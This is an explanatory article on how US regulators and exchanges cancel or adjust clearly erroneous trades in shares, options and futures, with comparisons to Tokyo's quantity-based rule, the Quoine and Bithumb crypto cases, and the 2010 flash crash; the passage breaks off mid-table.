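If a mistaken trade gets past the broker's checks and the price bands, the remaining US remedy is to cancel it. FINRA's Rule 11892 covers listed shares that brokers trade off the exchanges, and each exchange has a nearly identical rule for trades on its own market. Since October 2022, these rules have offered little help with mistakes made during the day, when price bands are supposed to prevent the worst ones. They matter mainly for trades made in the early morning, evening and night.

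A FINRA officer who reviews a trade has four questions to answer:

1. Does the rule allow a review of a trade made at that time of day?
2. What is the reference price?
3. How far is the trade's price from the reference price, as a percentage?
4. Does that distance reach the threshold?

If it does, the officer normally declares the trade null and void.

### Trades between 9:30 and 4:00

A trade made in regular hours stands unless one of these exceptions applies:

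- The price-band plan does not cover the security or the trade. The plan leaves out rights and warrants, which entitle their holders to buy shares at a set price, and it does not normally apply to the opening auction.
- No price bands were available at the time, or a technical fault at a broker let the trade through outside them.
- The listing exchange had already halted trading in the security.
- The bands came from a wrong reference price. This exception covers only new listings, shares affected by a change such as a split or merger, and shares that reopened after a pause without an auction.

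The last exception requires an officer to decide what a share was worth. FINRA gives examples in a filing the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2022). In one, a company trading at $50 splits off a business worth a fifth of the total. Traders confuse the two companies, and the new share opens at $50 when it should be worth $10. The officer uses $10 as the reference price for judging the trades. In another, a share that closed at $20 on the unlisted market opens at $0.20 on its first day on an exchange because someone entered an order incorrectly, and the officer uses $20 as the reference price.

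In each case the officer calculates from an available figure, such as an offering price, a split ratio or the previous day's close. For a share that reopens without an auction, the officer uses the band price that triggered the pause. That price was $22 in the example of the $20 share that reopened with a reference price of $50. With the example's 10% band, FINRA would cancel purchases at $24.20 or more, so a buyer who had paid $50 would get the money back.

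When price bands are missing, the officer uses the percentages from the price-band plan, because a trade should stand if working bands would have allowed it. A heavily traded $60 share has a 5% band, so a sale at $57 or less would qualify for cancellation.

Exchanges do not seem to have applied this consistently. NYSE used the plan's percentages after it skipped its opening auctions in January 2023, but the cut-off for Berkshire Hathaway in June 2024 matched the 3% in a separate table for securities outside the plan. FINRA's filing may explain the 3% cut-off, because it mentions "some issue with processing the price bands" as a reason a trade might fall outside the plan.

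### The percentage table

For trades outside regular hours, and for securities that the price-band plan leaves out, FINRA uses these thresholds:

| Reference price or type of case | 9:30 to 4:00, securities outside the plan | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Event in 5 to 19 securities | 10% | 10% |
| Event in 20 or more securities | 30% | 30% |
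| Funds that multiply an index's returns | not applicable | regular-hours percentage × the fund's multiple |

If P is the price of the trade and R is the reference price, the distance is

|P − R| ÷ R.

Suppose a share last traded at $40, and at 5:30 p.m. someone sells 1,000 shares by mistake at $35.50. The distance is

($40 − $35.50) ÷ $40 = 11.25%.

That is more than 10%, so FINRA would cancel the trade. At $36.10, the distance would have been 9.75% and the trade would have stood. A sale at exactly $36.00 qualifies for cancellation, because a trade only has to reach the threshold, not exceed it.

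A worse mistake can therefore cost less. The seller who got $36.10 loses $3,900 compared with the last sale, while the seller who got $35.50 loses nothing. Any fixed threshold has this effect, so a trader whose mistake falls just short of the threshold would have been better off making a bigger one.

The table also has jumps between its price levels:

| Last sale | Threshold outside regular hours | Distance needed |
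|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | 20% | $5.00 |
| $25.01 | 10% | about $2.50 |
| $50.00 | 10% | $5.00 |
| $50.01 | 6% | about $3.00 |

A sale at $21 stands if the last sale was at $25.00, but FINRA can cancel it if the last sale was at $25.01.

FINRA's *11893. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in OTC Equity Securities* avoids such jumps in some price ranges by using a sliding scale for unlisted shares. For example, the threshold falls gradually from 20% for a $1 share to 10% for a $5 share, so it would be about 15% for a $3 share if the scale is linear. The same approach would work for listed shares, though traders would find it harder to remember. FINRA has little experience with the sliding scale, because it rarely cancels trades in unlisted shares and expects the parties to settle nearly all their disputes privately.

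The threshold for a fund that multiplies an index's returns is the regular-hours percentage times the fund's multiple. Ordinary thresholds outside regular hours are twice the regular-hours percentages, so in the evening a fund that doubles an index's returns gets the same threshold as an ordinary share, and only a fund with a higher multiple gets a wider one. For example, a $40 fund that triples an index's returns has a threshold of 15%.

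### Errors that hit many shares at once

A faulty program can trade many shares in a few minutes, as Knight Capital's did. If erroneous trades occur in at least five securities within five minutes, the threshold for cancelling them no longer depends on the share price. It is 10% for an event in 5 to 19 securities and 30% for a larger one.

Suppose a program makes mistaken sales one evening. They include one share that last traded at $60 and sells at $50, 16.7% lower, and another that last traded at $20 and sells at $17, 15% lower.

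| Number of securities affected | Sale at $50 (last sale $60) | Sale at $17 (last sale $20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Cancelled | Stands |
| 5 to 19 | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| 20 or more | Stands | Stands |

The owner of the program would be better off with 19 affected securities than with 20. The cutoff at 20 is hard to justify as a test of whether a sale was a mistake, since the same sale at $50 is no more reasonable when 19 other securities are also affected. It makes more sense as a way to limit disruption. A large event can involve thousands of people who have already bought or sold something else in response, and FINRA notes that they may need "immediate finality".

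In these large events, the last sale price may already be distorted, so FINRA and the exchanges can agree to use prices from a specific moment before the event began. They also agree on the period under review, which may be longer than five minutes, and cancel every trade in that period at a price 30% or more away from those earlier prices.

### Choosing the reference price

The reference price is usually the last sale on any market immediately before the trade under review. The price-band plan instead uses the average price of trades over five minutes. According to the SEC's notice, FINRA considered using that average for clearly erroneous reviews too, but thought that calculating it could make them too slow.

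The last sale is quick to look up, but one mistaken order can produce a series of trades. Suppose a share last traded at $40, and a mistaken order then sells at $38, $36, $34 and $32. Each price is less than 10% below the one before, so no trade reaches the evening threshold when compared with the previous sale. The last three reach it when compared with $40. Rule 11892 refers to the last sale before the "execution(s) under review", which seems to allow an officer to treat the series as one event and measure every trade from $40. FINRA's rule for unlisted shares expressly lists the last sale "prior to a series of executions" as an option.

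News can move a price far from the last sale without anyone making a mistake. If a company whose shares last sold at $40 announces at 4:05 p.m. that it has lost its largest customer, the next trade might be at $30, which is 25% lower. For trades outside regular hours, an officer may choose another reference price because of news, extreme volatility, a long period with little trading or widespread technical trouble.

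The choice of reference price will probably matter more as overnight trading grows, because the last sale before an overnight trade may be hours old. Nasdaq's clearly erroneous rules will apply during the night session that the SEC approved in April 2026.

In overnight trading, too, price bands again permit some trades that can later be cancelled. If a share closed at $60 and last traded at $60 in the evening, the temporary overnight bands allow it to trade anywhere between $48 and $72. Under FINRA's table, a trade at $56.40 or less is far enough from $60 for an officer to cancel it, so an overnight purchase at $50 could be completed within the bands and then cancelled.

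### What else an officer may consider

Outside regular hours, the percentage does not always settle the matter. An officer may also consider, among other things:

- news about the company and conditions in the wider market
- how heavily the share was trading and how much its price was moving
- system malfunctions
- recent halts, stock splits, reorganizations and new listings
- whether the trade fits the share's usual trading pattern

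These factors can explain why a trade far from the last sale was deliberate. It is less clear that they can help someone whose trade was too close to the last sale to meet the threshold. On its *Clearly Erroneous Filing* page, where members request reviews, Nasdaq tells them that it does not normally cancel trades below the threshold. The officer's remaining discretion therefore mostly favors letting trades stand.

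The officer may not use the additional factors when an event affects five or more securities. Considering the news and trading pattern of each share would take time, and different officers could easily reach different conclusions about trades that came from the same faulty program.

### Cancellations without a percentage

FINRA can cancel some trades regardless of price, including those made after the listing exchange has declared a halt. Suppose an exchange halts a share at 11:00, but a technical fault delays the message and brokers go on trading it for another four seconds. FINRA's officer must cancel those trades, even if their prices were normal. If an exchange lifts a halt by mistake and then restores it, the officer must also cancel the trades made in between.

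The other group involves false information about a security. Suppose investors believe each of a company's warrants gives the right to buy ten shares, when it gives the right to buy only one. The warrants may trade at $20 for hours without a sudden price movement, so comparing each price with the last sale would not reveal the error. FINRA may treat all the trades as one event if they were based on the same "fundamentally incorrect or grossly misinterpreted issuance information" and that information caused a severe error in valuation.

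FINRA must cancel these trades before trading starts on the day after the last one. If the exchange halts the security first, FINRA must act before trading resumes. It cannot cancel purchases in an initial public offering or trades that have reached their settlement date.

FINRA calls this a "multi-day" event, but faster settlement has reduced the number of days of trading it can cancel. When the SEC (2014) published the proposal, trades took three business days to settle, and most now take one. If investors trade on the false information on Monday and Tuesday, and FINRA learns of it on Tuesday afternoon, Monday's trades have already reached their settlement date and must stand, though Tuesday's may still be cancelled.

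### Deadlines and appeals

An executive vice president in one of two FINRA departments, or an officer they designate, decides whether to cancel the trade. They generally have 30 minutes after learning of it to decide, or until trading starts the next day in extraordinary circumstances.

A broker normally cannot demand a review from FINRA. It may ask for one if a technical fault at the broker caused a trade outside the price bands, but it must certify that the fault was real. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04* (2010) states that a broker cannot appeal if FINRA decides not to cancel a trade.

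A firm whose trade is cancelled can appeal, but under FINRA's *11894. Review by the Uniform Practice Code (“UPC”) Committee*, FINRA must receive the appeal in writing within 30 minutes of notifying the firm. At least three members of an industry committee hear it, and no more than half of them may come from market making. They usually decide on the same day, or by the next trading day if the appeal arrives after 3:00 p.m.

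The cancellation stays in force during the appeal. If FINRA voids a purchase at 6:00 p.m. and the buyer has already resold the shares, the buyer must appeal by 6:30 and may owe shares overnight without knowing whether the original purchase will be reinstated. The previous rule, FINRA's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, gave firms notified after 4:00 p.m. until 9:30 the next morning to appeal.

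Nobody can appeal a decision that FINRA made jointly with an exchange. This fits the aim of giving related trades the same result, because a successful appeal in one market could leave half of a trader's position cancelled and the other half in place. FINRA also excludes appeals over trades that a technical fault allowed outside the bands, although a note to Rule 11892 still says a broker may appeal them under Rule 11894. Parties who have used up their appeals may take their dispute to arbitration.

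When brokers trade a share off the exchanges and there is no related trading on an exchange, FINRA generally decides for itself whether to cancel the trade. Otherwise it tends to follow the exchanges.

### Asking Nasdaq for a review

Nasdaq uses the same percentages as FINRA but lets its members start the process. A member that has made a mistake must file a written request within 30 minutes of the trade. The request must include the trade's time, price and size, whether the member bought or sold, and a factual reason for thinking the trade was clearly erroneous. The member must also answer a simple sum on the online form, presumably to keep out automated filings.

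Nasdaq can accept a request up to 60 minutes after the trade if the price was extreme and the trade happened outside regular hours or in a security that the price-band plan leaves out. A price is extreme if it differs from the reference price by more than three times the normal threshold. For a share that last traded at $40, an extreme price in the evening would be below $28 or above $52. A price outside the share's range for the past year may also qualify. The extra time makes sense because an extreme price is strong evidence of a mistake, even if the member was slow to notice it.

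The ordinary deadline for requesting a review limits how long a trader can wait to see whether a doubtful trade pays off. Once Nasdaq has notified the other side, the member that made the request cannot withdraw it alone, though both sides can agree to end the review. Nasdaq generally rules within 30 minutes of receiving the request and must rule before regular trading begins on the next trading day.

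Under Nasdaq's amended rule (*Exhibit 5*, 2022), a member's first two unsuccessful cancellation requests in a calendar month are free, and each further one costs $250. Nasdaq counts each security separately, so a member that requests cancellations in five securities and gets none pays $750. The fee is trivial compared with most losses worth disputing, but it may discourage firms from filing automatically whenever a trade goes badly.

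The exchanges' rules otherwise match closely. In a filing published by the SEC (2022), IEX described its amendments adopting the 2022 changes as substantially identical to those of another exchange, Cboe BZX.

### How fixed numbers replaced discretion

American officials once had much more freedom. FINRA's *Notice to Members 00-10* (2000) explains that a Nasdaq officer could cancel a trade, refuse to act, or change the trade's terms to reach an "equitable rectification". The officer could in principle move a mistaken sale from $30 to $45 if that seemed fair to both sides. The later FINRA rule for off-exchange trades also set no percentage thresholds. It let an officer cancel or modify trades after a system failure or in extraordinary market conditions, by 3:00 p.m. on the next trading day.

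Officers could use their discretion to consider the whole case, but traders could not predict the result, and two exchanges could rule differently on the same mistake.

In 2009 the exchanges and FINRA adopted common percentages so that traders would know the standard in advance, get a final answer quickly and receive the same treatment wherever their orders executed. The percentages were the same as in today's table, except that a single 10% threshold covered every event in five or more securities. The exchanges also agreed on a 30-minute deadline for requests, and Nasdaq said in a filing published by the SEC (2009) that this was already its practice. FINRA gave up its power to modify trades, so its officers could only cancel a trade or let it stand.

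That arrangement lasted a few months before the crash of 6 May 2010. Exchanges then cancelled 20,761 trades priced at least 60% away from the reference price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. In September 2010 the SEC approved further changes, initially as a trial that lasted twelve years. They introduced the 30% threshold for events in 20 or more securities and reduced the power of exchanges and FINRA to depart from the numerical thresholds. The proposals also removed special percentages for volatile market openings because, as an SEC notice (2010) explains, the new threshold would cover large events at that time of day.

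Before October 2022, a broker could buy a $60 share within its price band and still have the trade cancelled because the price was more than 3% from the last sale. Two commenters had pointed out this conflict between the bands and the cancellation rules before the bands began, and in 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended letting trades inside the bands stand.

The exchanges and FINRA adopted that principle in 2022. FINRA argued that traders would have more certainty and that the bands could be considered "superior protection" because they prevent bad trades. Nasdaq also gave up its power, in extraordinary circumstances, to use a lower percentage than the table's after a system malfunction.

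FINRA's argument works for prices outside the bands, but some people lost protection against mistakes inside them. For example, a less heavily traded share at $60 has a 10% band. If someone mistakenly sells 1,000 shares at $55 during the day, the price is 8.3% below the last sale. An exchange could have cancelled that trade under the old 3% threshold. Now it stands, and the seller loses $5,000. Someone trading an ordinary share between $3 and $25 in the middle of the day lost no such protection, because the old threshold was 10% and the band is no wider than that.

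This seems a reasonable trade-off, because the seller could have prevented the loss with a limit order at a sensible price, whereas the buyer had no way of knowing that the trade might later be cancelled. But American markets now let larger mistakes stand during the day than they did before 2022, at least in expensive shares.

### J-Com under the American table

The first J-Com shares traded at ¥672,000, and most of Mizuho's order then stood at ¥572,000. The distance between the two prices is

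(¥672,000 − ¥572,000) ÷ ¥672,000 ≈ 14.9%.

J-Com's shares cost thousands of dollars each, so they would have been in the table's highest price level, where the threshold is 3%. An exchange using the 2009 American rules could have cancelled every sale at ¥651,840 or less. That would have saved Mizuho most of its loss at the buyers' expense.

Under today's rules, the table would not normally apply at that hour. A 10% price band around ¥672,000 would have stopped sales below ¥604,800, at least until the reference price moved. If the bands had failed, the threshold would have been the plan's 10%, and the sales at ¥572,000 would still have qualified for cancellation.

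An officer might also have decided that ¥672,000 was a bad opening price for a new share and used the offering price of ¥610,000 instead. The sales at ¥572,000 would then have been only 6.2% below the reference price and would have stood. Whether the trades were cancelled could therefore depend on which of two defensible prices the officer chose.

Neither calculation uses the ¥1 price or the size of the order, which revealed the mistake, because no trade took place at ¥1 and the table ignores quantity. A 15% fall is not especially unusual on a company's first day of trading, but an offer to sell 42 times as many shares as the company had was obviously a mistake.

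## Price adjustment, no-cancel ranges and markets without a cancellation rule

When FINRA reviews a trade in a listed share, it can only cancel the trade or let it stand. American options exchanges can also adjust the price, which is now their usual remedy. Futures exchanges also prefer to adjust prices, but they won't review a trade if its price was fairly close to the market. The Tokyo Stock Exchange cancels trades only when an error is so large that the shares probably cannot be delivered. Some platforms have no rule for erroneous trades, so which trades they may undo depends on their contracts and on general law.

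### How options exchanges measure an error

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. One contract normally covers 100 shares. A large company can have hundreds of different options, many of which rarely trade. The last sale of an option may be days old, so its price is a poor reference.

The exchanges therefore use current quotes to find a "theoretical price". Under a rule that the Chicago options exchange Cboe filed with the SEC (Cboe, 2019), this is normally the lowest offer on any US exchange just before the trade for a mistaken purchase, or the highest bid for a mistaken sale. If one order trades at several prices, Cboe uses the quotes from just before the order arrived, so the order cannot distort its own theoretical price.

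The gap between quotes can also be too wide to show much about what an option is worth, as when the best bid is $0.01 and the best offer is $4.00. Exchange staff then set the theoretical price themselves if the gap was narrower at some point in the previous ten seconds, but use the quote anyway if it was wide throughout.

That was hard on customers who traded just after the market opened, before there were any earlier quotes. Cboe gives an example in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (Federal Register, 2022). An option opens with those same quotes, and a customer pays $4.00 one second later. In the third second, the quotes narrow to $2.00 and $2.10. The old rule gave the customer no relief. Staff may now look at the first ten seconds after the opening to set a theoretical price, but the customer still gets no relief if the quotes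 narrow only in the twelfth second.

The exchange then compares the difference between the trade's price and the theoretical price with two sets of thresholds:

| Theoretical price | Obvious error | Catastrophic error |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| $2 to $5 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Above $5, up to $10 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Above $10, up to $20 | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| Above $20, up to $50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
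| Above $50, up to $100 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Above $100 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

For an obvious error, customers have 30 minutes after the trade to ask for a review. Brokers and professional traders, who do not count as customers, have 15 minutes. For a catastrophic error during regular trading hours, everyone normally has until 7:30 a.m. Chicago time the next day.

### Changing the price

To correct an obvious error, the exchange moves the price most of the way back to the theoretical price. For a mistaken purchase,

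new price = theoretical price + base amount × size multiplier.

The base amount is $0.15 if the theoretical price is below $3, and $0.30 otherwise. The multiplier is 1 for up to 50 contracts, 2 for 51 to 250, 2.5 for 251 to 1,000, and 3 for anything larger. For a mistaken sale, the exchange subtracts the amount instead of adding it.

Suppose the best offer for an option is $2.00. A trading firm's mistaken order uses up the few contracts on offer at that price and then buys 100 more from another firm at $2.60. That is $0.60 too high, enough for an obvious error but not for a catastrophic one. The new price is

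$2.00 + $0.15 × 2 = $2.30.

The 100 contracts cover 10,000 shares, so the buyer had overpaid by $6,000. The adjustment reduces the overpayment to $3,000, which the seller keeps.

The seller also keeps the trade, which may matter more. Professional sellers of options often buy or sell the underlying shares straight away to offset their risk. If the exchange cancelled the option trade, the seller would still have the share position and could lose money if the share price moved. Adjusting the option's price reduces the seller's profit but doesn't create this risk.

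Until July 2022, US options exchanges normally cancelled a trade made in obvious error if either side was a customer. Cboe's *Correction* (2022) explains that all of them now adjust the prices of these trades too, unless the new price would violate the customer's limit price.

This exception mainly protects a customer who did not make the mistake. An adjustment always moves the price in favor of the side that made the error, so it can't break that side's limit. But if the seller in the example were a customer with a minimum price of $2.50, the exchange would cancel the trade, because $2.30 is below her limit. If her limit were $2.20, she would have to accept $2.30.

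A firm that uses the longer deadline for catastrophic errors gets less back, because the exchange sets the adjusted price by adding the catastrophic threshold to the theoretical price, or subtracting it, instead of using the smaller base amount. If a firm buys ten contracts at $3.50 when the theoretical price is $2.00, it has overpaid by $1,500. If it reports the error within 15 minutes, its price falls to $2.15 and its loss to $150. If it doesn't notice until that evening, its price falls to $3.00 and it still loses $1,000.

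Under the 2019 rule, the exchange charged $5,000 for a catastrophic error claim if it found no such error, so filing one over $1,500 would make little sense. In September 2026, Cboe proposed dropping this charge and collecting $500 when a review panel upholds the original decision.

The rule also covers some trades that follow from an error. If a mistaken trade triggers someone else's stop order, the exchange cancels the resulting trade, provided a party asks in time. If a stock exchange cancels a share trade, options trades made while the false share price was visible can also qualify for adjustment or cancellation.

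### Goldman Sachs's orders at $1

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. According to the SEC's announcement of its settlement with the bank (SEC, 2015), the cause was a configuration error in new software meant to match Goldman's own options orders with its clients' orders.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Goldman Sachs Neither Admits Nor Denies, to Pay $7 Million* summarizes the SEC's findings on the bank's checks. Thousands of the orders were priced at $1. Goldman's daytime price checks would have stopped them, but the checks it used before the market opened were much looser. Another control blocked outgoing orders when there were too many messages, but an employee lifted several of these blocks.

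About 1.5 million contracts traded at the start of the session, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). The exchanges then cancelled many of the trades and adjusted the prices of others. Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million without the cancellations and adjustments, according to SEC figures in The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). It also paid a $7 million penalty.

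The relief was therefore worth up to $462 million, almost exactly what Knight Capital had lost a year earlier, when the exchanges gave it little relief. Most of Knight's trades were priced too close to the market to be cancelled. Goldman's orders put the same price on options of very different value, so many of its trades were probably far beyond any reasonable threshold.

Cboe's rule now has a separate procedure for errors on this scale. It applies if the trades under suspicion would still cost those who made the error at least $30 million after adjustment, on a worst-case estimate of $0.30 a share. If all 1.5 million of the contracts that traded that morning were suspect, the estimate would be

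1,500,000 × 100 × $0.30 = $45 million,

even before the multiplier for large trades. A combination of other measures, such as the number of contracts and trades, can also trigger the procedure. The exchanges then agree on which period to review and which quotes to use. They adjust the prices of all the obvious errors in that period, and nobody can appeal. They cancel trades only if an adjustment would break a customer's limit or if they cannot make the adjustments in time.

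### Prices the exchange will not review

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. When someone reports a mistaken futures trade to CME Group, which runs several of the main American futures exchanges, its staff first check whether the price was inside a "non-reviewable range" around the market price (Rule 588, CME Group, 2020). If it was, the trade stands. The current CME Group rulebook also prohibits claims for losses from mistaken trades inside the range.

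For futures trades outside the range, the main remedy is a price adjustment. In its filing with the federal futures regulator, CME Group justified this as a way to protect the party that had not made the error. Traders used to call the range the "no-bust range". CME Group's *Revisions to Rules 587, 588 and 622* (2010) explains that the exchanges changed the name in December 2010 because by then they were mostly adjusting trades instead of cancelling ("busting") them.

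Gulf Mercantile Exchange's *Non-Reviewable Range* sets the no-cancel range for its Oman crude oil future at $1.00 a barrel. Suppose oil is trading at $70 and a trader buys 100,000 barrels by mistake at $70.90. The trader has paid $90,000 too much and has no remedy. The seller knows immediately that the trade will stand and can act on that.

The percentages for shares have a similar effect. Some futures exchanges have gone further. In an old bulletin, BrokerTec Futures Exchange set a range of 18 ticks (the smallest steps in which a price can move) and let trades inside it stand even if both parties wanted to cancel. The exchange wanted traders to be able to rely on its prices, and people outside a trade may have based decisions on its price. Cboe, by contrast, gives the two parties until the next morning to agree on a new price or a cancellation.

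Like the percentages for shares, BrokerTec's range ignored errors in quantity.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-time market monitoring* requires American futures exchanges to have the power to adjust or cancel trades when a system fault or a mistaken order disrupts the market. Their standards for doing so must be clear, fair and public. The European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments also requires exchanges to be able to cancel, vary or correct trades in exceptional cases, but it doesn't set a percentage.

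### Tokyo's rule after J-Com

The cancellation rule that the Tokyo Stock Exchange adopted after the J-Com case took effect on 30 September 2007. Unlike the American rules, it bases cancellation mainly on the quantity traded relative to the company's number of listed shares. The table applies the thresholds in Japan Exchange Group's *Canceling Executed Transactions* to J-Com's 14,500 shares.

| Threshold | J-Com equivalent | What the exchange does |
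|---|---|---|
| Order above 5% of listed shares | 725 shares | Asks the broker to confirm the order |
| Mistaken trades above 10% | 1,450 shares | Halts trading |
| Mistaken trades above 20% | 2,900 shares | Normally lets the broker apply for cancellation |
| Order above 30% | 4,350 shares | Rejects the order automatically |

Mizuho's order for 610,000 shares would have been far above the last threshold, so the system would have rejected it. For a smaller order, the exchange can stop matching while it asks the broker to cancel. This pause resembles one of the fail-safe measures the High Court named in the J-Com case.

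If the mistaken trades go through, the broker generally has 60 minutes from the halt to apply for cancellation. The exchange asks the broker what shares it owns, what it could borrow from large shareholders and how much money it could raise. It cancels the trades only if they are very likely to fail at settlement. Mizuho, which ended the day about 96,000 shares short, would easily have met this condition. But if its attempt to cancel the order had worked, its sales up to then, 1,822 shares or 12.6% of the company, would normally have stood.

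A cancellation covers every trade in the share from the first mistaken one until the halt, including trades between people unconnected with the error. Trading in the share then stays closed for the rest of the day and resumes the next day from the last price before the error.

Cancelling a trade can leave innocent investors short of money. Suppose an investor sells shares in the affected company and then spends the proceeds on another company's shares. If the exchange cancels the sale, the investor must still pay for the purchase. The exchange may then approve a replacement trade, in which the broker that made the mistake buys the investor's shares at the original price. The exchange limits how much each investor can restore this way, and brokers' trades for their own accounts don't qualify.

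Investors who still lose money can claim against the broker or the exchange only for intentional harm or gross negligence, according to Japan Exchange Group. The broker must pay a fee based on the value of the cancelled trades. The exchange considers cancelling trades far more disruptive than letting them stand, and takes this into account when deciding how to punish the broker.

Cancellations are likely to be very rare. Because the system rejects orders for more than 30% of a company's shares, a single order can normally lead to a cancellation only if it is for between 20% and 30% of them. If the company has a billion shares, the broker would have to trade more than 200 million before the halt. A mistaken sale of 1% of the shares would stand, even at a very bad price.

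The exchange generally announces the details of a mistaken order, including the broker's name, if the order is for more than 5% of a company and trades more than 7% away from the last price. The announcement warns investors not to trust the price, but it also tells them who may soon have to buy the shares back. In the J-Com case, investors who only guessed that someone would have to buy shares back pushed the price up to its limit.

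### Reversing trades without authority

A platform without a suitable cancellation rule can't safely invent one after the event. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and a serious fault in its software led to trades that gave a windfall to B2C2, a trader on the exchange. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment (2020), Quoine discovered the trades the next day. It thought the prices were highly abnormal, so it decided on its own to cancel the trades and reverse the payments between the accounts.

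B2C2 sued, and the trial judge rejected all of Quoine's defences. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the appeal judges agreed that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) explains that the reversal was a breach of contract despite the error in Quoine's software.

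An American exchange can cancel a trade at an absurd price because its members have accepted a rulebook that allows it. Quoine may have had an equally good reason to think something had gone wrong, but its terms did not give it the authority to cancel the trades. It might have avoided the lawsuit if its users had consented to cancellations in advance, as Instinet requires.

### The Bithumb payout

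Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, had to undo a mistaken payment rather than a mistaken trade. On 6 February 2026, an employee set the unit for promotional prizes to bitcoin instead of Korean won. The prizes were supposed to be between ₩2,000 and ₩50,000. One bitcoin was worth about ₩100 million, so a ₩2,000 prize became 2,000 bitcoin, worth about ₩200 billion.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026) gives the amounts as they stood the day after the error:

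| | Bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Credited by mistake to 249 users | 620,000 |
| Recovered before users sold or moved them | 618,212 |
| Sold or moved by users | 1,788 |
| Recovered from those 1,788 | about 1,660 |
| Still missing | about 126 |

Bithumb mistakenly credited users with 620,000 bitcoin, worth around $40 billion. *Bithumb Wins Lawsuit After Mistakenly Crediting Users With 620,000 BTC*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato, puts the exchange's actual holdings at about 40,000 bitcoin. If that is right, most of the credited bitcoin existed only as entries in Bithumb's records. A check that compared the payout with the exchange's holdings would have stopped the error.

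It also explains why Bithumb could recover so much so quickly. According to CryptoPotato, the exchange reversed most of the credits the same day by correcting its records. The users had given nothing in exchange for the extra bitcoin, and most had not yet done anything with it. Quoine, by contrast, had reversed completed trades between two parties.

The bitcoin that users sold caused more trouble. Trading continued for roughly 40 minutes, and CryptoPotato reports that the price on Bithumb fell by about 17%. Some affected traders received 110% compensation. Bithumb paid users about ₩2.5 billion ($1.6 million) in all (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

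The missing 126 bitcoin were worth about ₩13 billion. Bithumb asked the users to return what they had received, and four refused. It sued them in March, as 홍 reports in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (2026). The four claims total only about ₩714 million, so Bithumb presumably recovered most of the rest by agreement.

The lawsuits rely on a general rule in Korea's civil code that someone who gains at another's expense without a legal reason must return the gain. Bithumb had announced the size of the prizes in advance, which makes it hard for a winner to claim that thousands of bitcoin looked like the right amount. By early November, Bithumb had won three of the cases in the lower court, for about ₩5 million, ₩194 million and ₩15 million. A hearing in the fourth, for about ₩500 million, was set for 24 November.

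Keeping the money is less clearly a crime. In 2018 Samsung Securities, a Korean broker, made a similar error with units when it gave employees 1,000 shares, instead of a ₩1,000 dividend, for each share they owned. Seven people who sold the shares were later convicted. But in 2021 the Supreme Court acquitted a man who had moved ₩1.4 billion of mistakenly credited bitcoin to another account, partly because it did not regard cryptocurrency as property for the purposes of embezzlement.

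CryptoPotato reports that authorities later required Korean exchanges to compare customers' balances with their actual holdings every five minutes. Such a check could reveal a mistaken payout before users had 40 minutes to sell, but it would not prevent the payout itself.

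## The cancellations after the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the dispute over fixed thresholds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. A few securities briefly traded for a cent or less. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled thousands of trades at prices at least 60% away from the security's price at 2:40 p.m. They chose the 60% threshold after the trades had taken place. Sellers whose trades fell just short of it got nothing back, and some buyers had already acted on trades that were then cancelled. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for such events, but this resolved only part of the dispute.

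### An afternoon of false prices

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures, investigated the crash together with the SEC. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes investors as nervous about European government debt that day. Soon after 2:30, selling sped up in both shares and stock-index futures. FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the regulators later blamed one large futures trade.

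As prices fell, many buyers withdrew. In some securities the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholders such as a bid of one cent. Some market makers posted these because they had to quote both a buying and a selling price, but they never expected to trade at them. With no better bids left, a market order to sell, or a stop order that had become one, could execute at one cent. The best bid for Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had traded near $40, dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Within one second, some Accenture shares sold for a cent and others for more than $30.

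Most securities did much better. About 86% of them stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The regulators' staff found no evidence that a fat-finger error had started the crash, though they could not rule one out. Nasdaq (2010) announced on the day of the crash that its systems had worked normally and that it had seen no sign of a technical failure at any member firm. The exchanges were therefore using a rule about errors to cancel trades in which nobody had found a mistake. FINRA defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any of its terms. That definition can barely cover these trades, because a price of one cent for a $40 share is obviously wrong whoever caused it. IOSCO had made no recommendation on how broadly error rules should apply, partly because the answer depends on an exchange's other emergency powers.

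### The 60% line

The SEC's chairman said five days later that officials from all the equity markets had worked out the standard as trading closed. Calculated Risk's *NASDAQ to Cancel Certain Trades* (2010), a post on a finance blog, relayed the news from Reuters at 6:53 p.m. on 6 May. The reference price was the price of the last trade at or before 2:40 p.m., and the review covered the next 20 minutes. If a fund last traded at $40, the exchanges would cancel trades at $16 or less or at $64 or more.

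| Cancelled on 6 May | Number |
|---|---|
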